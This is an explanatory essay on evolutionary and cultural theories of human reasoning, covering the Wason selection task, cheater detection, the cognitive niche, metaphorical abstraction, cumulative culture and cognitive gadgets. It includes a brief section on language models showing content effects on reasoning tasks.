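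This account predicts that people can do well on a task with letters and numbers, where nobody is cheating, if the wording helps. When the rule is changed to "if there is a D, there is not a 3," a D with a 3 would break it, and people correctly choose those two cards. Ragni and his colleagues regard the large effects of making cases that break the rule relevant and easy to picture as a challenge to Cosmides's theory.

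Sperber and his colleagues argued that the Wason task sheds no light on how people reason. They held that people draw inferences from the rule while working out what it means, then choose the cards that seem relevant. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that Sperber also objected to Cosmides and Tooby basing such strong claims about human reasoning on this one task. Cosmides and her colleagues replied with the school experiment, in which scores ranged from 64% to 26% although the rule and its meaning stayed the same. They also argued that a violation is most relevant when volunteers cheat in spite of the code numbers, because it shows that the safeguards have failed. Yet only 46% of participants answered that version correctly. This reply depends on their own judgment of what participants would find relevant. Nobody has turned the relevance account into a program that calculates relevance,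 so the two sides can keep disagreeing about which story should make people do best.

Jerry Fodor (2000) objected that the abstract puzzle and the drinking puzzle are different logical tasks. In the abstract puzzle, people test whether the rule is true, but in the drinking puzzle they take the law as given and check whether the drinkers obey it. Fodor argued that people read a rule of obligation as requiring something, in this case being over 19. A 16-year-old fails that requirement, but the abstract rule places no requirement on the card showing a 7.

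Fodor was right that comparing the card problem with the beer problem cannot establish a mechanism for catching cheats, because too much changes between them at once. But Cosmides and her colleagues also asked people to look for violations of descriptive rules, such as one that biologists enjoy camping, and few found the right cards. Fodor's distinction also cannot explain why people do better with sales receipts than with inventory forms, since the store requires something in both cases.

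### A patient who missed the cheaters

Evidence from brain damage does not depend on comparing a problem about beer with one about letters. In 1974 R.M., a 25-year-old man, had a bicycle accident that damaged the part of his brain above the eyes and the front of both temporal lobes. The damage also disconnected the amygdala, which is important for social and emotional judgments, on both sides. His IQ remained about average. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) gave him 18 problems about social contracts, such as having to keep a clean bunkhouse in order to go canoeing, and 23 about precautions, such as wearing a mask to work with toxic chemicals. The two sets had the same logical form and almost the same average length, and they were equally difficult for 37 people without brain damage.

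| | Precautions correct | Social contracts correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| Patient R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% |

R.B. and B.G. had extensive damage to overlapping areas, but neither had R.M.'s combination of injuries. If people used a single mechanism for all permission rules, damage to it should have impaired R.M.'s reasoning about precautions too. His family also said he did not notice when people took advantage of him.

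One patient is weak evidence, as Stone and colleagues acknowledged, and they hoped that someone would find a patient with the opposite pattern. R.M. also had trouble working out what other people thought and felt, so he may have lost some broader understanding of people that anyone needs to recognize a cheat. A separate ability in an adult also need not be an evolved one. A stroke can destroy someone's ability to read, even though humans did not evolve to read. Stone and colleagues said that they tested only whether the mechanism was separate in adults, not how it originated.

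### Fifteen theories and a meta-analysis

By 2017 Ragni and his colleagues could count 15 theories of Wason's puzzle, a number they called embarrassing. They tried to eliminate some by asking whether people decide about each card separately, as several theories assume. For each experiment they calculated

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of participants who chose a particular set of cards. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same set, and 2 if four sets are equally popular. They then simulated participants who picked each card as often as the real ones had, but without regard to the other cards. In an experiment with 351 real people, H was 2.8. The simulated average was 3.13, and none of 10,000 simulations gave a value as low as 2.8. Across the experiments, people's choices were consistently more predictable than independent choices would have been, so any theory that assumes independence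 is wrong.

They favoured one of the oldest theories, which Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970. According to the theory, people with no insight choose only cards that the rule mentions. With partial insight, they consider every card and may add the 7. With complete insight, they choose only cards that could break the rule. A model with three probabilities fitted the results for abstract, everyday and obligation rules, and did better than a rival model with four. On this theory, people approach every version of the task in the same way, and the content of the rule changes only how often they reach insight.

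That fits the data without a mechanism for catching cheats, but it does not explain why people find more insight when a mother may have cheated than when an old lady may have made a mistake. The model takes the probability of insight from the results. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer, in an abstract reproduced in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), also objected that the model is "non-identifiable", meaning that different settings of its probabilities produce the same predictions. They found that it often failed to fit the data and thought psychologists were still far from narrowing down the theories.

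### Language models show the pattern too

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and their colleagues gave Wason's puzzle to language models. The models did poorly on it, as people did, and every model tested did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. Like people, the models also tended to judge an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

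Language models are sensitive to content without having evolved modules for social life, so content effects in people do not by themselves show that people have such modules. This does not rule out Cosmides's explanation of the human results, because the models learned from text that people wrote. If people have a mechanism for catching cheats, they will write many more stories about cheats than about misfiled inventory forms, and a model may pick up the difference. An advantage for realistic rules is also a much cruder pattern than the one in the school experiment. A proper comparison of models with people would keep the rule fixed and vary only what the volunteers wanted.

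Those models were far weaker than the language models of 2026, so their mistakes are now of historical interest. Researchers still use the puzzle. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in 2026, describes a modified version that tests models for confirmation bias in English, Hebrew and Russian. A correct answer to the original would now be hard to interpret, because a model's training data may have included the solution from any of hundreds of papers about the puzzle.

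### Learning to turn over the 7

Logic lessons do little to help people with the Wason task. Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues found in 1986 that teaching people formal rules of inference did not improve their choices, but teaching them how obligations work did, even for rules that were not about obligations. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the later published version of the language-model study, reports that even people with substantial education in logic can fail the task. If people had a general reasoning ability that worked equally well on any subject as soon as they met it, they would not need the rule to be about underage drinking in a pub to choose the right cards.

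But people can learn to solve the abstract form. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reproduces a 2018 abstract reporting that when participants can choose repeatedly and see the results, they start with cards that fit the rule and then switch to cards that might refute it. Anyone who followed the explanation of the 7 can probably solve the same puzzle with new letters, and they would not be using a mechanism for catching cheats, because the puzzle involves no cheating. Cosmides and her colleagues allow that the mind contains "a few domain-general devices" beside its specialized ones. The Library Model, in which one general mechanism draws on many bodies of knowledge, also fits the results, since people know a great deal about bargains and nothing about why a D should go with a 3.

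Scientists have to solve the abstract form of the task in their work. In the nineteenth century, many doctors believed that anyone who had cholera must have been in close contact with an infected person. Others noticed people who had caught it without that contact, which is like turning over the 7 and finding a D.

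## Improvised cause-and-effect reasoning: the cognitive niche hypothesis

Catching cheats is a social skill, but foragers also have to get food from plants and animals that have evolved ways to avoid being eaten. In *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* (1987), John Tooby, who later worked on cheater detection with Cosmides, and the anthropologist Irven DeVore argued that the most distinctive thing about humans is how they defeat those defences.

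### Attacks that prey cannot evolve against

Except for fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing that would do better to keep it. Prey evolve speed, armour or burrows, and plants evolve poisons. Their enemies evolve better weapons and livers that can break down the poisons, but both sides change only over many generations. An animal's evolved defences are fixed within its lifetime, so a person who works out a new method of attack in an afternoon meets no evolved defence against it. Tooby and DeVore called such methods "surprise" attacks and the way of life that depends on them the *cognitive niche* (a niche is the role a species plays in its ecosystem).

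Flexible behaviour alone would not be enough to get food, because most things a person could try are useless or dangerous. The cognitive niche hypothesis therefore centres on cause-and-effect models. Someone who understands why a trap works can reject most bad designs without building them.

Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. Armadillos live several feet underground, in burrows that may run for many yards and have several entrances.

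1. The hunters look for a cloud of insects around an entrance, which they find only at burrows in use.
2. They light crusty material from old termite nests there, because it burns slowly and smokes heavily, and fan the smoke inside.
3. They watch for smoke coming out elsewhere and seal those entrances with dirt.
4. They put their ears to the ground, listen for the animal and dig where they hear it.

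On one hunt, the men dug several holes that missed. One man then tied a knot in the end of a vine and twirled it as he pushed it down the burrow, while the others listened for the knot and marked the spot above it. He broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. The next hole reached the armadillo, which had suffocated.

A burrow protects an armadillo from animals that dig, but not from people who can reason about insects, smoke, sound and distance together. The hunters had learned some of this from earlier generations and improvised the rest. Using the vine looks like improvisation, while using the termite fuel looks like tradition. Anyone who thinks foragers survive mainly on inherited knowledge will attribute most of the hunt's success to the fuel.

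According to data Pinker cites from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, men in foraging societies produce less food than they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and stays high until 45. That is late for a skill that needs only strength and speed, but we would expect it whether hunters were getting better at reasoning or still learning what their elders knew. The ages therefore do not settle how much hunters' success depends on each.

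If reasoning about causes is so useful, we need to explain why other animals didn't evolve more of it. Tooby and DeVore suggested that our ancestors had an unusual combination of advantages. Their hands could make things, and because they walked upright, they could carry materials and finished objects. They lived in groups, so one individual's discovery could benefit its relatives. Meat from the savannah could have supplied the large amount of energy that a bigger brain needs. This explanation is plausible but hard to test on a single species. Pinker points to comparisons across animals in which greater intelligence is associated with meat-eating, larger groups and longer childhoods.

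### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby think that specialized mechanisms usually beat general ones, which makes the cognitive niche awkward for them. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. A mechanism has *dedicated intelligence* if it is well designed for a fixed set of problems that recurred in a species' past. Human colour vision, for example, corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, even though at sunset it reflects far more red light than yellow. It cannot correct for the sodium lamps in car parks, which our ancestors never saw, so red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown under them.

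*Improvisational intelligence* also exploits conditions that are new, temporary or local. !Kung hunters in southern Africa poison their arrows with a beetle that is toxic only as a larva. No inherited mechanism could contain that fact, because most humans have never lived near the beetle.

It is hard to see how the ability to use what is peculiar to a single situation could evolve. Selection can tune a mechanism only to conditions that hold across much of a species' range and for many generations, and any mechanism can respond to a situation only by treating it as one of a type for which it has a procedure. Cosmides and Tooby could not explain this ability by general procedures such as the rules of logic, because they had argued that these face too many possibilities to work alone.

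The two authors suspect that nobody has a full account, and offer a partial one. Many specialized mechanisms working together can solve more problems than one can. They can also give general rules of logic content to work with and limit the number of possibilities to consider. A new situation may be a new combination of familiar parts. A hunter can think of the same man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son or a person with plans, and draw on different knowledge each time. This account predicts that people will improvise well with familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements and get stuck when the things are new.

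### Remembering where a fact holds

People who use local facts risk applying them where they don't hold, a danger that animals relying on lasting facts mostly avoid. Suppose a woman learns that the mushrooms near her camp are edible. If she remembers only "the mushrooms are edible", she may poison herself three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby propose that people tag information with where, when or according to whom it holds, and they call the system that manages these tags a *scope syntax*.

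The tags also apply to other people's beliefs. If Bo thinks his arrows are at camp, but someone has hidden them by the stream, then "Bo believes his arrows are at camp" helps predict where Bo will look. Anyone who drops "Bo believes" and remembers only that the arrows are at camp will look for them in the wrong place. Such mistakes multiply because people draw further conclusions from what they believe.

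Tags let people reason about things that have not happened. Cosmides and Tooby imagine an ancestor hunting a colobus monkey in a tree, with a branch of the next tree close by. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along the branches, and if he comes across the branches, it will escape down the trunk. If the neighbouring branch were gone, climbing the trunk would work, so he should break the branch first. While he works this out, he has to keep "the branch is gone" separate from his beliefs about the actual tree, or he will start climbing too soon. Breaking the branch makes the supposition true, and he can then follow his reasoning as a plan.

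The proposal explains how the hunter can imagine a branch missing without believing that it is, but not why he thinks of that branch rather than the many other things he could imagine changing. Cosmides and Tooby admit that it is easier to give examples of people combining different kinds of knowledge than to describe the machinery that does it. They have also moved closer to their opponents, because a system that tags facts about mushrooms, arrows, monkeys and other people's beliefs, and draws conclusions from all of them in one mental workspace, is domain-general in the ordinary sense, even if it relies on specialized mechanisms for much of its information.

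Improvisation also weakens the connection between what people can do and what selection favoured. The !Kung hunter has to look for beetle larvae that he can't use as food. A mind that can pursue such intermediate goals can pursue almost any goal, which Cosmides and Tooby describe as a by-product of improvisational intelligence. They count keeping this ability tied to goals that help reproduction as one of the main difficulties in its evolution. A mathematician who spends her life on prime numbers is using the same ability for a goal that has little to do with reproduction.

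### Pinker's answer to Wallace

Wallace asked how natural selection could have given foragers a philosopher's brain. Pinker answers that foragers needed most of that brain for foraging, and that people later reused its concepts for philosophy.

He thinks know-how, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Teaching someone to fish, unlike giving them a fish, leaves the giver with as much as before. Advice is therefore ideal for trading favours, since it can help the receiver a great deal while the giver loses little. Language makes advice easy to give, but language is useful only among people who cooperate, because nobody gains by informing an enemy.

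Grammar also matters for survival. Pinker, in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, points out that a traveller needs to know whether to take the trail that is in front of a big tree or the trail that the tree is in front of. The rules that distinguish these meanings apply to nouns and verbs in general, so people can use them to talk about anything.

Pinker explains our capacity for science and mathematics partly through *metaphorical abstraction*, the use of concepts that evolved for physical and social life to think about abstract subjects. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred, that a light went from green to red and that a meeting went from three to four. They also talk about forcing a door to open and forcing themselves to go. Some of the logic carries over with the words. Just as a parcel that moves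 from Paris to Istanbul is now in Istanbul and was not there before, a parcel that Michael gives to Lisa is now hers and was not hers before.

People can also apply social concepts to new domains. Scholars have to learn to share ideas the way villagers share food. They also have to stop deferring to rank when judging ideas, since a department head's position can entitle her to a larger office but not to agreement with her theories.

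Newton's first law shows what metaphorical abstraction could do in physics, whether or not Newton thought of it this way. Everyone knows that a rock stays where it is unless something moves it. If we treat speed as a place, a car "at" 20 metres per second stays there unless a force moves it to another speed. This is the first law, at least for travel in a straight line, and it contradicts the everyday belief that moving things slow down by themselves. The metaphor also gives correct numbers. If the brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, the car stops in 4 seconds, just as someone 20 kilometres from home who walks 5 kilometres an hour gets there in 4 hours.

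But the comparison with the walker soon stops helping, because it doesn't suggest how stopping distance changes with speed. The car averages 10 metres per second while braking, so it travels 40 metres before it stops. If it starts braking at twice the speed, it takes twice as long to stop and its average speed doubles, so it travels 160 metres, four times as far. To work this out, the student has to do mathematics, following speed and position together.

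### Evidence from speech, physics lessons and genes

Metaphors in everyday language are weak evidence by themselves, because people may say that a meeting "went" from three to four without thinking about movement, having simply memorized the expression. Pinker's best reply is that young children make mistakes they could not have copied from adults. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a word for place to talk about time. Another said that her doll was "scrunched from someone", as if the cause of the damage were the place it came from. Pinker also cites experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. These findings suggest that people do connect these ideas with space, but they don't show whether people could understand time or causes without those connections.

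Beginners in physics tend to think, as medieval scholars did, that a thrower puts impetus into a ball and that the ball slows as the impetus runs out. In 1982 the physics educator John Clement reported that most of the engineering students he tested thought an upward force was still acting on a coin after it had left the hand. Many still thought so after a course in mechanics. This fits Pinker's claim that abstract science does not come naturally, and it helps answer Wallace, who wrote as though people simply had the ability. But we would also expect the same mistake if children learned their physics by watching things slow down through friction. The mistake concerns motion and force, where evolved concepts should work best, so students have to override those concepts as well as extend them.

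Pinker also proposed a genetic test. If the hypothesis is right, genes with large effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of selection in the human lineage. In 2010 he thought the early results were favourable. Mutations in the gene FOXP2 impair speech and grammar, and researchers had interpreted differences between the human and great ape versions as a sign of selection. Mutations in another gene, ASPM, cause an abnormally small brain and lowered intelligence, and ASPM also showed signs of selection.

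This evidence now looks weaker. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and her colleagues examined FOXP2 in a larger and more diverse set of people and found no evidence of recent selection, though selection could have acted earlier. ASPM was never an ideal example because it affects brain size, and Pinker wanted to distinguish his hypothesis from those in which evolution changed only general properties of the brain. Geneticists have also learned that ordinary differences in intelligence reflect a very large number of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so testing a few genes provides little evidence about selection for intelligence. Such selection also would not show that people reason by metaphor, because theories of a general reasoning ability predict it too.

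### How far borrowed concepts can reach

The hypothesis explains the beginnings of abstract thought better than it explains what came later. A hunter who can imagine a missing branch can probably imagine a triangle with no thickness. But some mathematics was developed before anyone had a physical picture of it. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for equations such as x³ = 15x + 4, but applying it to this one required the square root of −121. No length or quantity gives a negative number when multiplied by itself. The engineer Rafael Bombelli nevertheless calculated with such roots by fixed rules, and in 1572 he showed that they cancelled and left the answer 4. Mathematicians did not generally adopt a spatial picture, in which multiplying by the square root of −1 is a quarter turn, until the nineteenth century.

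The best reply is that people can build metaphors on top of other metaphors. Once we think of speed as a place, we can think of a change of speed as movement, and that movement can have a speed of its own. Pinker holds that the mind can combine borrowed concepts into more and more complex structures, and he claims only that some people invented modern knowledge and that the rest can learn it. Even Bombelli had something physical to work with, the symbols on the page. Students still talk about carrying a term across the equals sign and cancelling it, as though it were an object.

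Terms in an equation can't be moved anywhere the way objects can, though algebra may feel like moving objects. Bombelli needed to know which moves were legitimate when he had no idea what the symbols stood for, and he could not learn this from handling objects. He could, however, check the answer, 4, by substituting it into x³ = 15x + 4, where both sides equal 64.

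## Knowledge accumulated across generations: cumulative culture and cognitive gadgets

Bombelli learned the formula he was testing from earlier Italian mathematicians, whose algebra came from the Arabic-speaking world. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans owe their success more to cumulative culture than to individual cleverness. They grant that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They conclude that the cognitive niche hypothesis gives individual reasoning too much credit.

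### Explorers who starved where others lived

Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik Inuit have lived there for almost a thousand years. Making even one of the tools they needed took a great deal of knowledge. A bow for hunting caribou has to send a heavy arrow a long way, and is simplest to make from a long piece of springy wood such as yew. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows, which bend more sharply and break if they are too thick. They kept the limbs thin and wide, curved them away from the archer, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches. People elsewhere glued the sinew on, but glue probably would not have held in the damp cold.

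In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out from Britain to find the North West Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. The next year, ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the men left on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He then completed the first voyage through the passage.

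Boyd and his colleagues point out that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to work out how to feed themselves. The comparison with Amundsen is imperfect, though, because more than a hundred of Franklin's men came ashore together, whereas Amundsen had a crew of six and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Local knowledge would probably have saved some of Franklin's men, though perhaps not all.

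A group can also lose knowledge it already has. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many older, knowledgeable people among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors, following custom, buried the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or *leisters*, the three-pronged spears other Inuit fished with. Without these tools, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few of the char that filled their streams. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all three. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

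This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition because the Polar Inuit were living in a familiar environment and had forty years to reinvent the kayak. They remembered that kayaks existed, so they lacked only the method of making them. They took up kayaks as soon as someone could teach them, so it is hard to argue that they had no use for them. The case shows only that a small community did not reinvent the kayak in that time, not that nobody could have.

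### Copying without understanding

Cosmides, Tooby and their colleagues also think culture matters, because once somebody has worked out a technique, others can learn it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying alone would not help a population adapt. Suppose a good technique adds 10 units of reproductive success and the effort of working it out takes away 4, leaving 6. The first copyists get the full 10, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and the more people copy from other copyists, the more often they pick up a technique that no longer works. Copying spreads until copyists also average 6, which leaves the population no better off than when everyone worked out techniques for themselves.

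Copying helps a population only if it also improves what people can copy. This can happen when people work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. It can also happen when people start from a good design. A small random change to a decent bow has about an even chance of improving it, but a large one will usually make it worse. If the maker's apprentices start from the improved bow, small gains accumulate.

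Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful. A hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting matters. Another hunter might combine the shape of one man's bow with the plaiting of another's and make a better bow than anyone had before, without knowing why it is better.

In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters made crude copies of the plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. They found that the hidden plate kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next fifty years hunters refined it into the modern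 keel.

People copy things they don't understand. Children who watch an adult open a puzzle box repeat even the steps that look unnecessary, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which reduces their risk of poisoning, but they give other reasons for doing so. Cooks in the Americas put chillies in meat dishes, which probably protected people from germs, although chillies hurt and infants dislike them. People who grow up with chillies learn to enjoy the burning, so culture can change dispositions as well as skills. Copying without understanding also spreads harmful practices and false beliefs.

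### How many people it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes a mathematical model in which a population can lose skills simply because it is too small. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich assumed that both groups had the same mental abilities.

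In his model, each person has some level of skill, *z*, which could be skill at making nets or fishhooks. Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" includes knowledge. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best person, and most do worse. The average skill changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where

- Δz̄ is the change in average skill per generation.
- N is the number of people in the pool of learners.
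- α is how far the most common result of copying falls below the skill of the person copied.
- β is how widely learners' results vary.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The equation follows in three steps:

1. Skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. In a group of N people, the best person is better than the average by about β ln N.
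2. The most common result of copying is α below the best person. Because of the long upper tail, the average result is a little higher, at α − βε below.
3. The average skill therefore rises by β ln N and falls by α − βε.

Skill neither rises nor falls when N equals the critical population, N* = e^(α/β − ε). *Model 9*, a tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, gives the same equations and compares an easier skill, for which α/β is 7, with a harder one, for which it is 9. With β set to 1, the equations give these results:

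| | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical population N* | about 616 | about 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +0.48 | −1.52 |

In Henrich's model, if a population falls from 5,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill but get steadily worse at the harder one. He estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 inhabitants, and 800 to 1,000 effective learners after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the skill. He thought this effect could explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools disappeared.

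Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour, skill did not depend on population size. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

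Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

which changes the speed but not the critical population. But this gives no change at all when p is 0, so it treats children as copying their parents without any average loss. If they lost as much as other learners do, the critical population would be larger.

The evidence from Tasmania is also weak. Vaesen and his colleagues say that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. After they stopped, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Vaesen and his colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools or culture, and six did not. Several found that environmental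 risk mattered instead.

Experimental results also conflict. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites studies in which improvements were more likely to accumulate in larger or partly connected groups. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when builders could learn from one earlier builder, but not when they could learn from two or four, which may have given them too much to remember. The model shows that a population could lose a skill even if none of its members became less able, but there is little reason to believe that population size was decisive in Tasmania. The Polar Inuit case does not depend on population size, because they lost their skills when the people who had them died.

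### Better wheels without better theories

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. Players tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. According to CNRS, France's national research centre, the wheel goes faster if the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher. A player who knows only about the first effect will push all the weights to the middle and lose the advantage of an off-centre weight.

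The players formed chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous player's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each player predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The wheels improved along the chains, but the players' understanding did not improve to match. In some chains, players also passed on written theories, but Derex and colleagues found that this did not noticeably speed up improvement. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and players who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities.

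François Osiurak and his colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reached a different conclusion. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes both studies. Osiurak's group held that people improve tools partly through technical reasoning, a nonverbal understanding of how physical objects behave that they can apply across situations. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* summarizes their result as showing that understanding helped the wheels improve. Högberg and his colleagues then ran the experiment with 90 more people and saw the same general trends. By the fourth player, the wheels were close to their maximum speed even when the experimenters had asked players to explain their reasoning. They argued that the experiment records people's behavior,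 which reveals little about how they think.

The task was also well suited to improvement without understanding. With 12 positions on each of four spokes, there were 20,736 possible wheels. A timer precisely timed each wheel a player tried, so the player could keep a faster one without knowing why it was faster. Hunters rarely get such clear results, because an arrow may miss for many reasons.

### Who makes the improvements?

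Defenders of the cognitive niche can reply that people must produce improvements, often by reasoning about causes, before anyone can copy them. Reimer's keel fits both accounts, because he understood his problem and deliberately borrowed a solution from ships, but the hunters made it work by accident.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works will succeed only as long as their situation stays the same. If the usual material runs out, for example, they need to know what it was for. Boyd and his colleagues accept that causal understanding helps people ignore irrelevant details, such as a bow's colour, but they think a rough understanding is enough if better bows reliably win out over worse ones.

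The claim that culture can accumulate without understanding is more convincing for bows than for algebra. Anyone can see how far an arrow flies, so people can pick the better bow without a theory of how bows work. A student who copies a proof without understanding it cannot tell whether a new one is correct. Mathematicians and scientists inherit most of what they know, but they have to understand much of it to add anything.

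### Cognitive gadgets

Boyd and his colleagues treat the ability to learn from others as shaped by natural selection. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people acquire much of that ability from culture too. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (Buskell, 2020) explains Heyes's distinction between "grist" and "mills". Culture supplies the grist, such as beliefs and ways of using tools. Heyes argues that it also builds some of the mills, the mental mechanisms that process this material. She calls them *cognitive gadgets*, and her examples include imitation, language and *mindreading*, the ability to work out what other people think and want. On her account, genes made only small changes to an ape-like mind, children build the gadgets through general learning processes and contact with other people, and groups with better gadgets did better than their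 rivals.

Literacy is the clearest case. People have written for only about 5,000 years, and until recently most could not read, so natural selection can hardly have produced a mechanism for reading. Yet a practised reader cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, and learning to read changes the brain. Culture can therefore produce a mechanism that is fast, automatic and specialized, like one of Fodor's modules.

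Imitation is hard to explain because a baby who copies an adult's face cannot see her own. Heyes thinks babies learn to match what they see with what they do, for example when adults imitate them. In 2007 she, Caroline Catmur and Vincent Walsh trained adults to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and their index finger when they saw a little finger move. Watching a finger move normally primes the same finger in the watcher. After the training, watching an index finger primed the little finger more, so experience can change the connection between seeing and doing that imitation depends on.

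Nativists, who think abilities such as imitation are largely innate, point to newborns. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly and found no reliable imitation of any gesture. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that the babies did copy tongue movements. Even if newborns do not imitate, imitation could still be largely inherited and appear later, as puberty does.

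The evidence on mindreading is similarly divided. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on deaf people in Nicaragua, whose sign language began to emerge in the 1970s. The oldest signers used few signs for thinking and knowing, and did worse than younger ones on tests like the one about Sally's marble. They improved as they learned those signs. Nativists can answer that language helps people use an ability they already have. Some experiments suggest that infants expect people to act on false beliefs before the infants can talk about beliefs, though attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed success. The best argument for the nativists is that children nearly everywhere learn to talk and to understand other minds without lessons, whereas few learn to read without them.

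Buskell also finds it puzzling that, in Heyes's account, information is only grist and yet can build a mill. He suggests that a learner's thinking can come to mirror the organization of the things she practises with. Students in Gujarat, India, spend three years learning to calculate on an abacus until they can do it with an imagined one. Priyanshi Somani, an expert in this method, won the overall title at the Mental Calculation World Cup in 2010. In one event, contestants had under three minutes to do ten sums, each adding ten ten-digit numbers. Her ancestors did not evolve to move imaginary beads. She learned the procedure from an abacus, but she also needed a memory for images and positions that the abacus did not give her. In Samuels's terms, she had acquired a new program, but not necessarily a new device to run it.

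### A population with records

If most human abilities depend on accumulated knowledge, then it took a population with records, rather than any single brain, to get from foraging to calculus. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe how hunter-gatherers divide knowledge among many people, so that nobody has to know everything. They estimate that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer sees more than 300. Some Ju/'hoansi people in the Kalahari exchange gifts with partners up to 100 miles away, and knowledge can travel with the gifts.

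Written records allow knowledge to outlive the people who had it. The Polar Inuit kept their knowledge in memory and in objects they buried with the dead, so an epidemic could destroy it. Gerolamo Cardano published the cubic formula in 1545, so Bombelli could work on it without being his pupil. Language models learn from much of the same written record.

But a population also needs capable individuals to accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees learn from one another too, yet those raised by humans have not learned algebra. A student can learn in a few years the algebra that mathematicians took centuries to develop. Her teachers can give her rules and worked examples, but she must then solve equations she has never seen. Copying alone cannot explain how she does that or which parts of her brain she uses.

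## Old brain circuits put to new use: reading, arithmetic and programming

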